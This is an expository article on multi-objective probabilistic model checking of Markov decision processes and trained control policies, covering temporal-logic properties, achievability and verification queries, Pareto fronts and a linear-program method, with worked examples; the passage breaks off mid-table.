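# Multi-policy model checking of learned policies against conflicting properties

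## Markov decision processes, policies and the properties checked on them

Probabilistic model checking is a method for computing, from a mathematical model of a system, the probability that the system has some precisely stated property. Early work in the 1980s dealt with randomised algorithms, according to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025). More recent work often concerns robots and other autonomous systems, where the object of study is a policy: a rule that chooses the system's next action. "Multi-policy model checking" means a computation that ranges over all the policies a system could follow and finds which combinations of conflicting properties a single one of them can satisfy. The usual name for it, and the one in the title of Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues' *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), is multi-objective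 model checking. (The "multi-policy learning" that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) mentions is a different thing, a branch of machine learning that trains a set of policies for different trade-offs.)

A delivery robot's trained controller has to get it to its destination without hitting anyone, using a small battery. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards, and the designer usually combines all three concerns into one number. Suppose arrival earns 100 points, a collision loses 100 and each unit of energy used loses 1. A controller that arrives in 95% of runs, collides in 5% and uses 10 units on average scores 80. So does one that arrives in 99%, collides in 1% and uses 18 units. If the operator can tolerate collisions in at most 2% of runs, only the second controller is acceptable, but the score doesn't distinguish it from the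 first.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, makes the general point that a penalty trades collisions off against progress but cannot enforce a bound on the probability of a collision. A heavier penalty may well reduce collisions, but the designer still has to check them separately to find out by how much.

The best policy for one property may not be the best for another. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) analyses Orchard, a cooperative children's game in which the players roll a die and pick fruit before a raven reaches the trees. The policy with the highest probability of winning (0.63) picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, while a policy chosen only for picking the cherries does so with probability 0.91.

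### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states with one starting state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function P. For every state s and every action a available in s, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′. Labels such as *goal* or *collision* mark the states that a property refers to. A reward structure can attach non-negative numbers to states and actions. Despite the name, these numbers often measure resources used, such as energy or time.

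At each step of a Markov decision process, an agent chooses one of the available actions, and chance then determines the next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, so anything else that affects the future must be part of the state. For example, a robot's state might include its position and battery charge.

The MDP assigns no probabilities to the choice of action. According to Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, this choice can represent an environment nobody has a model of, the order in which parallel components move, details the designers have left unspecified, or the options of a controller. For the robot, it represents the controller's options.

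Their tutorial contains a small example that is easy to calculate with. A system must carry out a task. It moves from the start to a decision state, where it can choose one of two procedures. The *safe* one succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1, and returns the system to the start to try again with probability 0.6. The *risky* one either succeeds or fails permanently, each with probability 0.5.

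### Policies and the chains they induce

In full generality, a policy maps the history of the run so far to a probability distribution over the actions available now. A deterministic policy always puts probability 1 on a single action, and a randomised policy need not. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state. A policy with finite memory also keeps track of one of finitely many modes, which it updates after each action. (Strategy, scheduler and adversary are other words for a policy in this literature.)

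Most neural networks trained for control take only the current state as input, so their policies are memoryless. The networks that Gross checks output one number per action, and the policy takes the action with the largest number, so it is also deterministic. If the policy instead uses the outputs as action probabilities, it is memoryless and randomised.

Once a policy has fixed every choice, chance alone drives the system. What remains is the induced Markov chain. For a memoryless policy π that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

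P^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

so, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes, each transition combines the randomness of the policy with that of the MDP. A model checker can work out probabilities on this chain numerically, with no simulated runs.

In the task example, suppose a policy takes the risky procedure with probability 0.4 and the safe one with probability 0.6 at every visit to the decision state. Each visit leads to success with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, to failure with probability 0.26, and back to the start with probability 0.36. The overall chance of success is therefore 0.38 / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.59.

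Forejt and colleagues describe a policy with memory that uses the 0.4/0.6 split on the first visit and plays safe from then on. Always playing safe succeeds with probability 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75, so this policy succeeds with probability 0.38 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.65. Its induced chain needs two copies of the decision state because the policy behaves differently there depending on its mode.

### Writing a property down

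Words like "safe" and "in time" are too vague to compute with, so the standard approach is to state properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a run unfolds. Hansson and Jonsson, in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, devised one for Markov chains to express requirements such as a 98% chance that a service follows a request within two seconds. It became known as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, extended it to systems that also contain nondeterministic choices.

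A PCTL requirement has the form P≥p [ψ] or P≤p [ψ], where ψ describes a set of runs and p is a threshold on their probability. Model checkers add an operator R for expected rewards. For the robot, typical requirements look like this:

| Kind of property | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P≥0.95 [ F goal ] | With probability at least 0.95, the robot eventually reaches its goal. |
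| Safety | P≥0.99 [ G ¬collision ] | With probability at least 0.99, the robot never collides. |
| Until | P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U goal ] | With probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal and has no collision before it does. |
| Time bound | P≥0.8 [ F≤10 goal ] | With probability at least 0.8, the robot reaches its goal within 10 steps. |
| Expected total reward | R{energy}≤50 [ C ] | The expected energy use over the whole run is at most 50 units. |

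The safety and until formulas look similar but can have very different probabilities under the same policy. A robot that stays parked away from everyone satisfies the safety formula with probability 1 because it never collides, but it satisfies the until formula with probability 0 because it never arrives. The until formula does not constrain what happens after arrival.

The operator C adds up rewards over the entire infinite run, so the total is finite only if the system eventually stays in states that add no reward. The property R{energy}≤50 [ F goal ] instead counts energy only until the system reaches the goal. But *Reward-based properties*, a page of the manual for the model checker PRISM, defines that value as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the goal is below 1. A robot with a 1% chance of never reaching the goal therefore has infinite expected energy use, however little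 energy it uses in the other 99% of runs.

PRISM's *The P operator* explains that a plain P formula is true of an MDP only if the bound holds under all policies. The model checker therefore compares the threshold with the minimum probability over all policies for a lower bound such as P≥0.95 [ F goal ], and with the maximum for an upper bound. This suits a system whose choices are made by an unknown environment. It is usually too strict for a robot's own controller, because the policies will include one that keeps the robot parked away from the goal.

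*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) distinguishes verification, which covers every policy, from synthesis, which looks for a policy that meets the requirement. According to PRISM's *Multi-objective properties*, multi-objective queries check by default whether some policy meets the requirement. A third option, for a controller that already exists, is to fix its policy in the MDP and check the induced Markov chain, which has no choices left to resolve.

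### Checking one property

Reachability is the basic case. Let T be the set of target states and let x(s) be the maximum probability, over all policies, of reaching T from state s. These numbers satisfy the following equations, which Baier, Hermanns and Katoen give in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*:

- x(s) = 1 if s is in T;
- x(s) = 0 if T is out of reach from s under every policy;
- x(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every other state.

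The last line is a Bellman equation. For each action available in a state, it averages the successor states' maximum probabilities of reaching T, weighted by the transition probabilities, and then takes the largest average. For the minimum probability, min replaces max, and the value is zero in states from which at least one policy avoids T altogether. A fixed deterministic policy leaves only one action per state, so the equation no longer needs a maximum.

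In the task example, the start leads straight to the decision state, so both have the same value x. The risky procedure has value 0.5 and the safe one 0.3 + 0.6x. The maximum solves x = max(0.5, 0.3 + 0.6x), which gives x = 0.75, reached by always choosing the safe procedure. The minimum solves x = min(0.5, 0.3 + 0.6x), which gives x = 0.5, reached by choosing the risky one. Every policy for this task therefore succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. The MDP as a whole satisfies P≥0.5 [ F success ] but not P≥0.6 [ F success ], although the policy with memory described above meets the second requirement with 0.65.

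The equations for the maximum can have more than one solution, and the correct one is the smallest. Suppose the system has an extra action that just waits at the start. The start's equation becomes x(start) = max(x(start), x(decision)), and the values 1 for the start and 0.9 for the decision state now satisfy all the equations. But waiting forever does not complete a task, so the true maximum is still 0.75.

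For small models, a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, gives exact values. For large ones, tools mostly use value iteration, which starts with 1 for the targets and 0 elsewhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand sides of the equations. In the task example, the values for the decision state rise through 0.5, 0.6, 0.66 and 0.696 towards 0.75. Forejt and colleagues stop once no value changes by more than 0.001 in a round, when the value for the start is 0.74849. The remaining error of 0.0015 is larger than the threshold, so a small last change does not by itself guarantee a small error.

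Other properties reduce to much the same computation. The probability of never colliding is 1 minus the probability of eventually colliding, so its maximum is 1 minus the minimum probability of eventually colliding. For "no collision until the goal", the model checker turns the collision states into dead ends and then computes the probability of reaching the goal. For a bound of k steps, it applies the equations exactly k times. For expected cost until a target, it first checks for states where the value is infinite, then adds the cost of each step to the right-hand side of the equations.

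For reachability without a time bound, some deterministic memoryless policy always attains the maximum probability, and another attains the minimum. This helps when comparing a trained network with the best possible policy, because a deterministic memoryless network can in principle match it. With a step bound, such a policy may no longer be enough, because the best action may depend on how many steps are left, and the policy would then have to keep track of that number.

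The guarantee also concerns one property at a time. Forejt and colleagues assign a cost of 2 to getting from the start to the decision state, then 3 to the safe procedure or 6 to the risky one, with the cost of the decision state itself included in the last two figures. Always taking the risk costs 2 + 6 = 8, which is the minimum expected cost until the task ends in success or failure. Always playing safe costs 5 per attempt and needs 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average, so its expected cost is 12.5. Playing safe gives the highest chance of success, but its expected cost is more than 50% higher than that of taking the risk, which gives the lowest chance.

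### An example with three actions

Etessami and colleagues reduce this kind of conflict to a single decision. The start state has three actions, a1, a2 and a3, and there are two targets, P1 and P2. The two properties are F P1, eventually reaching P1, and F P2, eventually reaching P2.

| Action | Probability of reaching P1 | Probability of reaching P2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.8 |
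| a3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary model checking handles each column separately. The maximum probability of reaching P1 is 0.6, from the policy that takes a1, and the maximum for P2 is 0.8, from the policy that takes a2. Neither policy has any chance of reaching the other target. Action a3 is the only one of the three that gives a nonzero probability of reaching each target, but it is optimal for neither property, so neither policy takes it.

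## What it means to check several properties at once

Action a3 in the three-action example may still suit someone who needs a reasonable chance of reaching each target. To find out, they first have to decide what "Does the system meet these requirements?" means. It can mean whether one given policy meets them, whether at least one policy does, or whether every policy the model allows does. The answers can differ even on a very small model.

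*Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, models a machine that does two jobs in sequence. The policy chooses a slow or fast mode for each attempt at a job. The slow mode takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy and never fails. The fast mode takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy but fails with probability 0.1, and the machine then has to attempt the job again. A job done only in fast mode needs 10/9 attempts on average, or about 1.1 units of time and 22.2 of energy.

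Suppose the operator wants an expected total time of at most 5 and an expected energy use of at most 30. Let T(σ) and E(σ) be these expected totals under a policy σ. We consider only policies that finish both jobs with probability 1.

| Question | Formula | Answer for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Does this policy π meet both requirements? | T(π) ≤ 5 and E(π) ≤ 30 | No, if π does the first job fast and the second slowly |
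| Does some policy meet both? | ∃σ: T(σ) ≤ 5 and E(σ) ≤ 30 | Yes |
| Do all policies meet both? | ∀σ: T(σ) ≤ 5 and E(σ) ≤ 30 | No |
| What is the shortest expected time within the energy limit? | minimum of T(σ) subject to E(σ) ≤ 30 | 49/11, or about 4.45 |
| What is the whole trade-off? | all pairs (t, e) with T(σ) ≤ t and E(σ) ≤ e for some σ | The best pairs run from (6, 20) to (2.2, 44.4) |

All of these answers follow from a single number s, the expected number of jobs that the machine finishes in slow mode. The other 2 − s jobs finish in fast mode, so

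T = 3s + (2 − s) · 10/9 and E = 10s + (2 − s) · 200/9.

A larger s means more time and less energy. The time requirement holds when s is at most 1.47, and the energy requirement when s is at least 1.18.

### One policy or some policy

Once the policy is fixed, the machine is a Markov chain, and T and E are two numbers. Doing the first job fast and the second slowly gives s = 1, an expected time of 4.1 and an expected energy use of 32.2, which meets the time requirement but misses the energy requirement. The two checks are independent, and adding a third requirement would not change either result. The same is true of a trained network with a fixed policy, because training has already resolved, well or badly, any conflict between the requirements.

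The requirements may still be compatible even though the energy check failed. To find out, the operator needs an achievability query, which is true if a single policy meets all the requirements. Forejt and colleagues' linear program finds such a policy. At each attempt at the first job, the policy chooses the fast mode with probability 5/6 and the slow mode with probability 1/6. It then does the second job slowly. This gives s = 13/11, or about 1.18, so the policy uses exactly 30 units of energy and takes 4.45 units of time.

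If the operator tightens the time limit to 4, no policy meets both requirements. Each is still easy to meet alone, since doing everything fast takes 2.2 units of time and doing everything slowly uses 20 units of energy. But the time limit requires s to be at most 0.94, and the energy limit requires it to be at least 1.18. In symbols, "∃σ A and ∃σ B" is true here because σ can differ between the two requirements, but "∃σ (A and B)" is false because no single σ meets both.

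The answer can also depend on which policies σ ranges over. With the original limits of 5 and 30, no deterministic policy meets both requirements, even if it has memory. A deterministic policy that starts the first job in fast mode does at most a tenth of that job slowly, on average, and likewise for the second. So s is either 2 or at most 1.1, never between 1.18 and 1.47. A "yes" that relies on randomisation may therefore not hold for someone who wants to deploy a deterministic network.

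### All policies

Forejt and colleagues call a question about all policies a verification query. With "and" between the requirements, it splits into separate checks:

∀σ (A and B) is equivalent to (∀σ A) and (∀σ B).

A policy that violates the left side must violate A or B, so one of the separate checks will find it. For example, every policy for the machine has an expected time of at most 6 and an expected energy use of at most 45. A model checker confirms this by computing the two maxima, 6 and 44.4, separately, even though they come from different policies.

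With "or", the query no longer splits. Every policy for the machine satisfies "T ≤ 5 or E ≤ 30", because exceeding the time limit requires s above 1.47 and exceeding the energy limit requires s below 1.18. Yet neither half holds for all policies: doing everything slowly takes 6 units of time, and doing everything fast uses 44.4 units of energy. Two separate checks would both fail and leave the question open. The model checker has to look for one policy that violates both halves, which is an achievability query again:

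∀σ (A or B) is equivalent to: there is no σ with (not A) and (not B).

The existential forms mirror this, in that "some policy meets A or B" splits but "some policy meets A and B" does not. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) covers all four combinations. One example is reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9 while encountering an error with probability at most 0.2. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the two forms that do not split, and does so for a wider class of properties, including long-run ones such as returning to a charging station infinitely often.

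Etessami and colleagues rewrite any more complicated query, which may combine properties with "and", "or" and "not", as a list of achievability queries, some with strict thresholds. The list can grow exponentially with the length of the original query, but in typical applications the query is tiny compared with the MDP.

### If A holds, then B holds

"Whenever a policy meets A, it also meets B" means the same as "every policy violates A or meets B", so it belongs with the forms that do not split. The statement is about policies, not individual runs. If A is "arrives with probability at least 0.9" and B is "collides with probability at most 0.01", a policy that meets both can still have runs in which the robot arrives after a collision.

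The main use of such implications is assume-guarantee reasoning, a way to verify a large system in parts. Suppose a component M1 sends commands to a component M2. The combined model can have as many states as the product of the two, which may be too many to analyse. So the verifier picks an assumption A and a guarantee G, then checks separately that M1 satisfies A and that M2 satisfies G whenever its inputs satisfy A. Together these results imply that the whole system satisfies G. The second check succeeds if no policy for M2 satisfies A and violates G.

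Forejt and colleagues apply this to the two-job machine and a controller that tosses a fair coin at the start. On heads it requests one slow job and then uses only the fast mode, and on tails it uses the fast mode throughout. They want to show that the expected total time is at most 19/6, or about 3.17. As the assumption they take "at most 0.5 slow jobs in expectation", which they can check on the controller alone. On the machine alone, s ≤ 0.5 gives T ≤ 20/9 + 0.5 · 17/9 = 19/6, which is the required bound. (The conclusion covers only fair policies, under which each component keeps taking steps.)

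They also tried the method on much larger systems, including a randomised protocol that lets three processes reach agreement. On the largest version, with 65.6 million states, PRISM ran out of memory, while checking the parts separately took 28 minutes and gave an upper bound of 11,840 expected steps. The bounds can be loose, because an assumption usually leaves out some of what the other component does. In two smaller versions, the true maximum was 212 steps, and the method gave 214.3 for one and 260.3 for the other. Forejt and colleagues call their results "very close" to the true ones, which is fair for the first figure, but the second is about 23% too high.

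### The best value and the whole trade-off

Sometimes only one of the limits is firm. An operator with 30 units of energy and no particular deadline can ask for the shortest expected time within that budget. This is a numerical query. In general it has the form

maximum of Pr(φ) over all policies σ that meet Ψ,

where φ is the property to optimise and Ψ stands for the requirements on the others. It can also minimise, or use an expected reward in place of the probability. For the machine, the answer is 49/11. If the budget is below 20, no policy can finish both jobs within it, and the query has no value. Forejt and colleagues used queries of this type to design a power manager for an IBM disk drive, minimising its power consumption under limits on the expected queue of requests and the expected number of lost ones.

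Lower bounds on expected rewards can make these queries misleading. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that chooses once between repeating an action that earns nothing and repeating one that earns 1 each time. Suppose it must follow the unrewarded loop with probability at least 0.999 and have an expected total reward of at least a million. A policy that enters the rewarded loop with probability 0.001 meets both requirements, because a small chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite. Such an answer could hide a mistake in the model, so their method first tests for this situation and rules it out.

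An operator with no fixed limits may want to see the whole Pareto front, which is the set of achievable combinations in which no value can improve without another getting worse. For the machine, the front is a straight line. With 20 units of energy, the shortest expected time is 6. Each additional unit of energy saves about 0.15 units of time, until at 44.4 units the machine does everything fast. The operator decides which point on the line to use.

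One way to choose is to rank the properties. A lexicographic order first makes the most important property as good as possible, then uses whatever freedom remains to improve the next one. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, illustrate it with a game show in which a contestant rolls dice for a bike, a surfboard or both. The best options include these:

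| Option | Probability of winning the bike | Probability of winning the surfboard |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of dice, rolling the red die until it shows a prize | 1 | 1/3 |
| Second pair, rolling the red die until it shows a prize | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second pair, rolling the green die once | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A contestant who ranks the bike first chooses the top row, and one who ranks the surfboard first chooses the middle row. Neither chooses the balanced option in the bottom row, because under a lexicographic order no gain in the second property can make up for any loss in the first. This rule makes sense if the first property is safety and every fraction of a percent matters, but in other cases it can mean giving up a large gain in the second property for a tiny gain in the first.

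The show also requires contestants to set a limit on the number of rolls in advance and stay within it. Berthon and colleagues treat this as a sure requirement, which must hold on every possible run, including runs with probability 0. This is stricter than requiring it to hold with probability 1. The red die of the first pair shows "repeat" on half its faces, so rolling it until a prize comes up ends with probability 1, but an endless series of repeats is still possible. With a limit of ten rolls, the probability of winning the bike is 1 − 1/1024. A higher limit brings the probability closer to 1, but no permitted policy reaches 1.

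### Separate thresholds and the joint event

Action a3 reaches each of its two targets with probability 0.5, so it meets the requirements P≥0.5 [ F P1 ] and P≥0.5 [ F P2 ]. But every run reaches only one target, so the probability of reaching both is 0. Separate thresholds constrain how often each property holds, but they don't directly constrain how often the properties hold in the same run.

If two properties hold with probabilities a and b, the probability that both hold in the same run lies between a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in 90% of runs and avoids collisions in 90%. It does both in 90% of runs if the same runs fail on both counts, but in only 80% if no run fails on both. Multiplying the two figures gives 81%, which is right only if the failures are independent. In a robot they rarely are, since a collision may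 well stop it from reaching the goal. The range of possible values widens with more properties, and ten properties that each hold with probability 0.99 may all hold together with a probability as low as 0.9.

If what matters is the joint event, the requirement should say so:

P≥0.85 [ (F goal) ∧ (G ¬collision) ].

This is one property with one threshold, so finding the best policy for it is an ordinary single-property problem. The model may still need extra states to record whether a collision has already happened.

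Separate thresholds are the better choice when some failures are worse than others. An operator might accept a late delivery in 10% of runs but a collision in only 0.1%, and a single threshold on the joint event cannot express that difference. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) gives the example of a download service that promises premium customers at least 5 Mbps on 95% of connections and at least 8 Mbps on 80%, but promises users of its free service at least 0.8 Mbps on 60%. The paper studies requirements on long-run averages, for which its algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of reward functions with a joint threshold and exponential in that number with separate thresholds. If every threshold is 1, joint and separate thresholds are equivalent.

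A requirement on an expected value constrains individual runs less than either of these. A robot that uses 10 units of energy in 95% of runs and 800 in the rest has an expected use of 49.5, which meets a limit of 50. But if its battery holds 60 units, it runs flat in 5% of runs. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore combine both kinds of requirement, for example by maximising an investor's expected long-run return while keeping the return non-negative with probability at least 0.95.

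### Comparing one probability with another

In all of these requirements, the thresholds are numbers that someone has chosen in advance. Other requirements compare two probabilities with each other. A designer might want a server to answer two clients with equal probability, whatever that probability turns out to be. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, study such relational properties, and their follow-up, *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026), points out that no achievability query can express even the basic example

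∃σ: Pr^σ(F A) = Pr^σ(F B).

The main illustration is John von Neumann's trick for getting a fair coin toss from a biased source of bits. The procedure reads two bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise starts again. If each bit is 0 with the same probability p, the pairs 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so the result is fair. But is it still fair if p can change from bit to bit, anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61?

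Gerlach and colleagues model the changing bias as the policy's choice and check whether the results 0 and 1 have equal probabilities under all policies. The probabilities can differ, but always by less than 0.05. The worst case is easy to find by hand and occurs when p is always 0.61 for the first bit of a pair and 0.59 for the second. The pair 01 then has probability 0.2501 and the pair 10 has probability 0.2301, so the procedure returns 0 with probability 0.521 and 1 with probability 0.479.

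To check this automatically, they assign a reward of 1 to the result 0 and −1 to the result 1. The expected reward is the difference between the two probabilities, so its minimum and maximum over all policies show how far apart the probabilities can get. They also show whether some policy makes the probabilities equal. If the minimum is negative and the maximum positive, a policy can choose at random at the start whether to follow the minimising or the maximising policy, with odds that make the expected reward zero.

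Reading more bits does not fix the trick. A generalised version reads 200 bits and returns the first if there are as many zeros as ones. In the 2026 experiments, the two results could differ by more than 0.1 with this version, possibly because the source can bias the result at 200 points per round instead of two.

A relational property can also compare different policies:

∀σ₁ ∀σ₂: Pr^σ₁(F goal) ≈ Pr^σ₂(F goal).

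This property holds when the choices in the model make almost no difference to whether the system reaches its goal. The formula would be trivially true if both sides used the same σ. Gerlach and colleagues test the property on a grid where a robot follows a fixed route and a janitor moves freely. If the janitor starts in the corner where the robot's route ends, the property holds because the janitor cannot hinder the robot. If the janitor starts one cell away, the property fails because the janitor can always block the route.

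The difficulty of these checks depends on which policies are allowed. If policies can use memory and randomisation, comparing two probabilities takes polynomial time. The general problem, which allows weighted sums of any number of probabilities, is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The difficulty comes from having to track which targets a run has already visited. This tracking is unnecessary if the system can never leave a target, or if each probability has its own policy.

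Equality is harder to decide when policies must be deterministic and memoryless, even though there are only finitely many such policies. The problem becomes NP-complete even for two targets. The proof encodes the problem of finding a path that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once. Each move along an edge succeeds with probability 1/2, so the probability of reaching the first target gives the number of vertices the path has visited. The probability of reaching the second target is fixed at the value that a path through all the vertices would give. A memoryless deterministic policy that returned to a vertex would repeat the same cycle, so it can match that value only by visiting each vertex once. This difficulty does not arise when checking one given network, because the model checker only has to compute both probabilities and compare them.

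Relational properties belong to a larger family called probabilistic hyperproperties, which relate several sets of runs to each other. Some of these compare runs step by step, for instance to check whether two runs always visit a certain state at the same moments. No algorithm can decide every query on an MDP in a logic that can express such conditions. Restricting the logic also makes checking much faster. On one security benchmark with 423 states, HyperProb, a tool for the more general logic, took 51 minutes even though it considered only deterministic memoryless policies, while Gerlach and colleagues' tool took less than a second.

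### Who makes the choices

As with a single requirement, "some policy" is the right reading if the designer makes the open choices, and "all policies" if an unknown environment does. Often both make choices. A robot decides where to drive, and the people around it decide where to walk. The model is then a stochastic game, which Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, in *PRISM-games*, define as an MDP with its states divided among players. The player who owns the current state picks the action, and chance determines the next state as before. With the robot as player 1 and everyone else as player 2, the question becomes

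∃σ₁ ∀σ₂: A and B.

The robot has to commit to a single policy σ₁ that meets both requirements against every policy σ₂ of the other players. Reversing the quantifiers would make its task easier, because it could then choose a different σ₁ for each σ₂.

Games are harder to solve than MDPs. For a single property, finding a policy takes polynomial time in an MDP, while for games Kwiatkowska and colleagues give only the weaker bound of NP ∩ coNP. For some queries with several requirements, their tool supports only restricted kinds of game, such as those that end with probability 1 whatever the players do.

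Once a trained controller's policy is fixed, only the other players in the game still have choices, and the game becomes an MDP in which the environment picks the actions. Requirements joined by "and" must then hold under all of the environment's policies, so the model checker can verify them one at a time.

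## Which combinations of properties one policy can achieve

If the designer makes all the open choices in a model, an achievability query has an exact answer that a computer can often find quickly, largely because the problem is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point with one coordinate per property, and the question is which points policies can reach.

### The achievable set and the Pareto front

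Take k properties that should all have a high probability. A policy σ gives them the probabilities t₁(σ), …, tₖ(σ). Etessami and colleagues define the achievable set as

U = { r : some policy σ has tᵢ(σ) ≥ rᵢ for every i }.

A list of thresholds r belongs to the set U if a single policy meets all of them, so a list in U stays in U when any of its thresholds is lowered. For a quantity that should be small, such as energy use, the threshold is a maximum, and the list stays in U when that threshold is raised.

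The Pareto front consists of the points in U that no other point in U matches or exceeds in every coordinate. With two properties, U is an area in the plane and the front is its upper right edge.

In the three-action example, actions a1, a2 and a3 give the points (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), whose coordinates are the probabilities of reaching P1 and P2, respectively. If policies had to be deterministic, the front would consist of only these three points.

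### Mixing policies

Randomisation fills the gaps between the points. Suppose a policy makes one random choice before the run starts. With probability λ it follows σ₁ for the entire run, and otherwise it follows σ₂. Property i then has probability

λ · tᵢ(σ₁) + (1 − λ) · tᵢ(σ₂),

which is a point on the straight line between the two original points. By varying λ, the policy can reach every point on that line. So U contains the line segment between any two of its points, which is the definition of a convex set. The argument works for expected rewards too.

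Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, give the example of a commuter who can cycle or take the train during a strike. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 minutes on more than 90% of days and to average less than 27 minutes. No deterministic policy achieves both, even one that counts failed attempts to catch a train. A mixture of two policies does achieve both. On some days the commuter waits for the train however long it takes, and on others they give up after two attempts and cycle.

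Main and Randour prove that a mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies can match any achievable combination of d expected values, provided that these values are finite under every policy. Matching a policy's full behaviour can take many more. For example, a policy that tosses a coin at every step of an infinite run is equivalent to a mixture of uncountably many deterministic ones.

### A linear program for reachability

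Etessami and colleagues use a linear program to check whether a particular list of thresholds is in this convex set. They begin with the case where the targets are absorbing, meaning the system never leaves a target once it enters one. They also remove all states from which no target is reachable.

For each remaining state s outside the targets and each action a, the program has a variable n(s, a). It stands for the expected number of times that the policy takes a in s over the whole run. These numbers cannot be negative, and they must satisfy a flow equation for each state:

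Σₐ n(s, a) = init(s) + Σₛ′ Σₐ′ P(s′, a′, s) · n(s′, a′).

The left side is the expected number of departures from s. The right side is the expected number of arrivals, where init(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. Each requirement then adds one inequality. If Fᵢ is the i-th target set and P(s, a, Fᵢ) is the probability that a leads from s straight into it, the inequality is

Σₛ Σₐ P(s, a, Fᵢ) · n(s, a) ≥ rᵢ.

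The sum is the expected number of times the system enters Fᵢ. Since it can do so at most once, this equals the probability of reaching Fᵢ.

The program has a solution exactly when some policy meets all the thresholds. To get such a policy from a solution, divide each count by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = n(s, a) / Σ_b n(s, b).

If the total is zero, the policy never visits the state and can do anything there. The resulting policy is memoryless and usually randomised. For expected rewards, Forejt and colleagues multiply each count by the reward for that action and add up the products, so a limit on energy or cost is one more linear inequality.

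The task with a safe and a risky procedure shows how this works when the system can return to a state. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and sends the system back with probability 0.6, while the risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and never sends it back. Including the cost of getting to the decision, an attempt costs 5 or 8 units respectively. If n_safe and n_risky are the expected numbers of attempts, then

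- n_safe + n_risky = 1 + 0.6 · n_safe (flow);
- success probability = 0.3 · n_safe + 0.5 · n_risky;
- expected cost = 5 · n_safe + 8 · n_risky.

The flow equation gives n_risky = 1 − 0.4 · n_safe, so the success probability is 0.5 + 0.1 · n_safe and the expected cost is 8 + 1.8 · n_safe. Suppose the operator wants a success probability of at least 0.65 and an expected cost of at most 11. Then n_safe must be between 1.5 and 1.67. With n_safe = 1.5 and n_risky = 0.4, the policy chooses the safe action with probability 1.5/1.9, or about 79%, at every visit.

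An earlier policy for this task used memory. It chose the risky attempt with probability 0.4 on the first visit and the safe one on every later visit. Its expected counts are 0.6 + 0.36 · 2.5 = 1.5 safe attempts and 0.4 risky ones. These counts are the same as before, so both policies succeed with probability 0.65 and have a cost of 10.7. Memory makes no difference here because the success probability and the cost depend only on the counts, which a memoryless policy can reproduce.

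According to *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), when costs are discounted, so that later costs count for less, letting policies depend on history adds no new points to the Pareto front, but deterministic policies can miss parts of it.

The argument from counts has a gap, since a policy that keeps moving between states forever may have infinite counts. Etessami and colleagues close it with a proof by contradiction. Suppose some policy achieves a point r that no memoryless policy achieves. The set of points that memoryless policies achieve is convex, so a line, or a plane in higher dimensions, separates it from r. This means there are non-negative weights that give r a higher weighted sum than every memoryless policy. But maximising a weighted sum of these probabilities is an ordinary single-reward problem, and a deterministic memoryless policy always attains the maximum, so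 r cannot exist. It also follows that every corner of the front belongs to a deterministic memoryless policy.

### The three-action example solved

In the three-action example, the system makes one choice, at the start. The counts n₁, n₂ and n₃ are therefore just the probabilities of choosing a1, a2 and a3. If x is the probability of reaching P1 and y that of reaching P2, then

n₁ + n₂ + n₃ = 1, x = 0.6n₁ + 0.5n₃ and y = 0.8n₂ + 0.5n₃.

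Two combinations of x and y give the boundary of the achievable set:

- 5x + y = 3n₁ + 0.8n₂ + 3n₃, which is at most 3;
- 0.6x + y = 0.36n₁ + 0.8n₂ + 0.8n₃, which is at most 0.8.

The inequalities x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, 5x + y ≤ 3 and 0.6x + y ≤ 0.8 define the set. The front runs from (0.6, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8), with one corner for each action.

| Thresholds for P1 and P2 | 5x + y (limit 3) | 0.6x + y (limit 0.8) | Policy that meets them |
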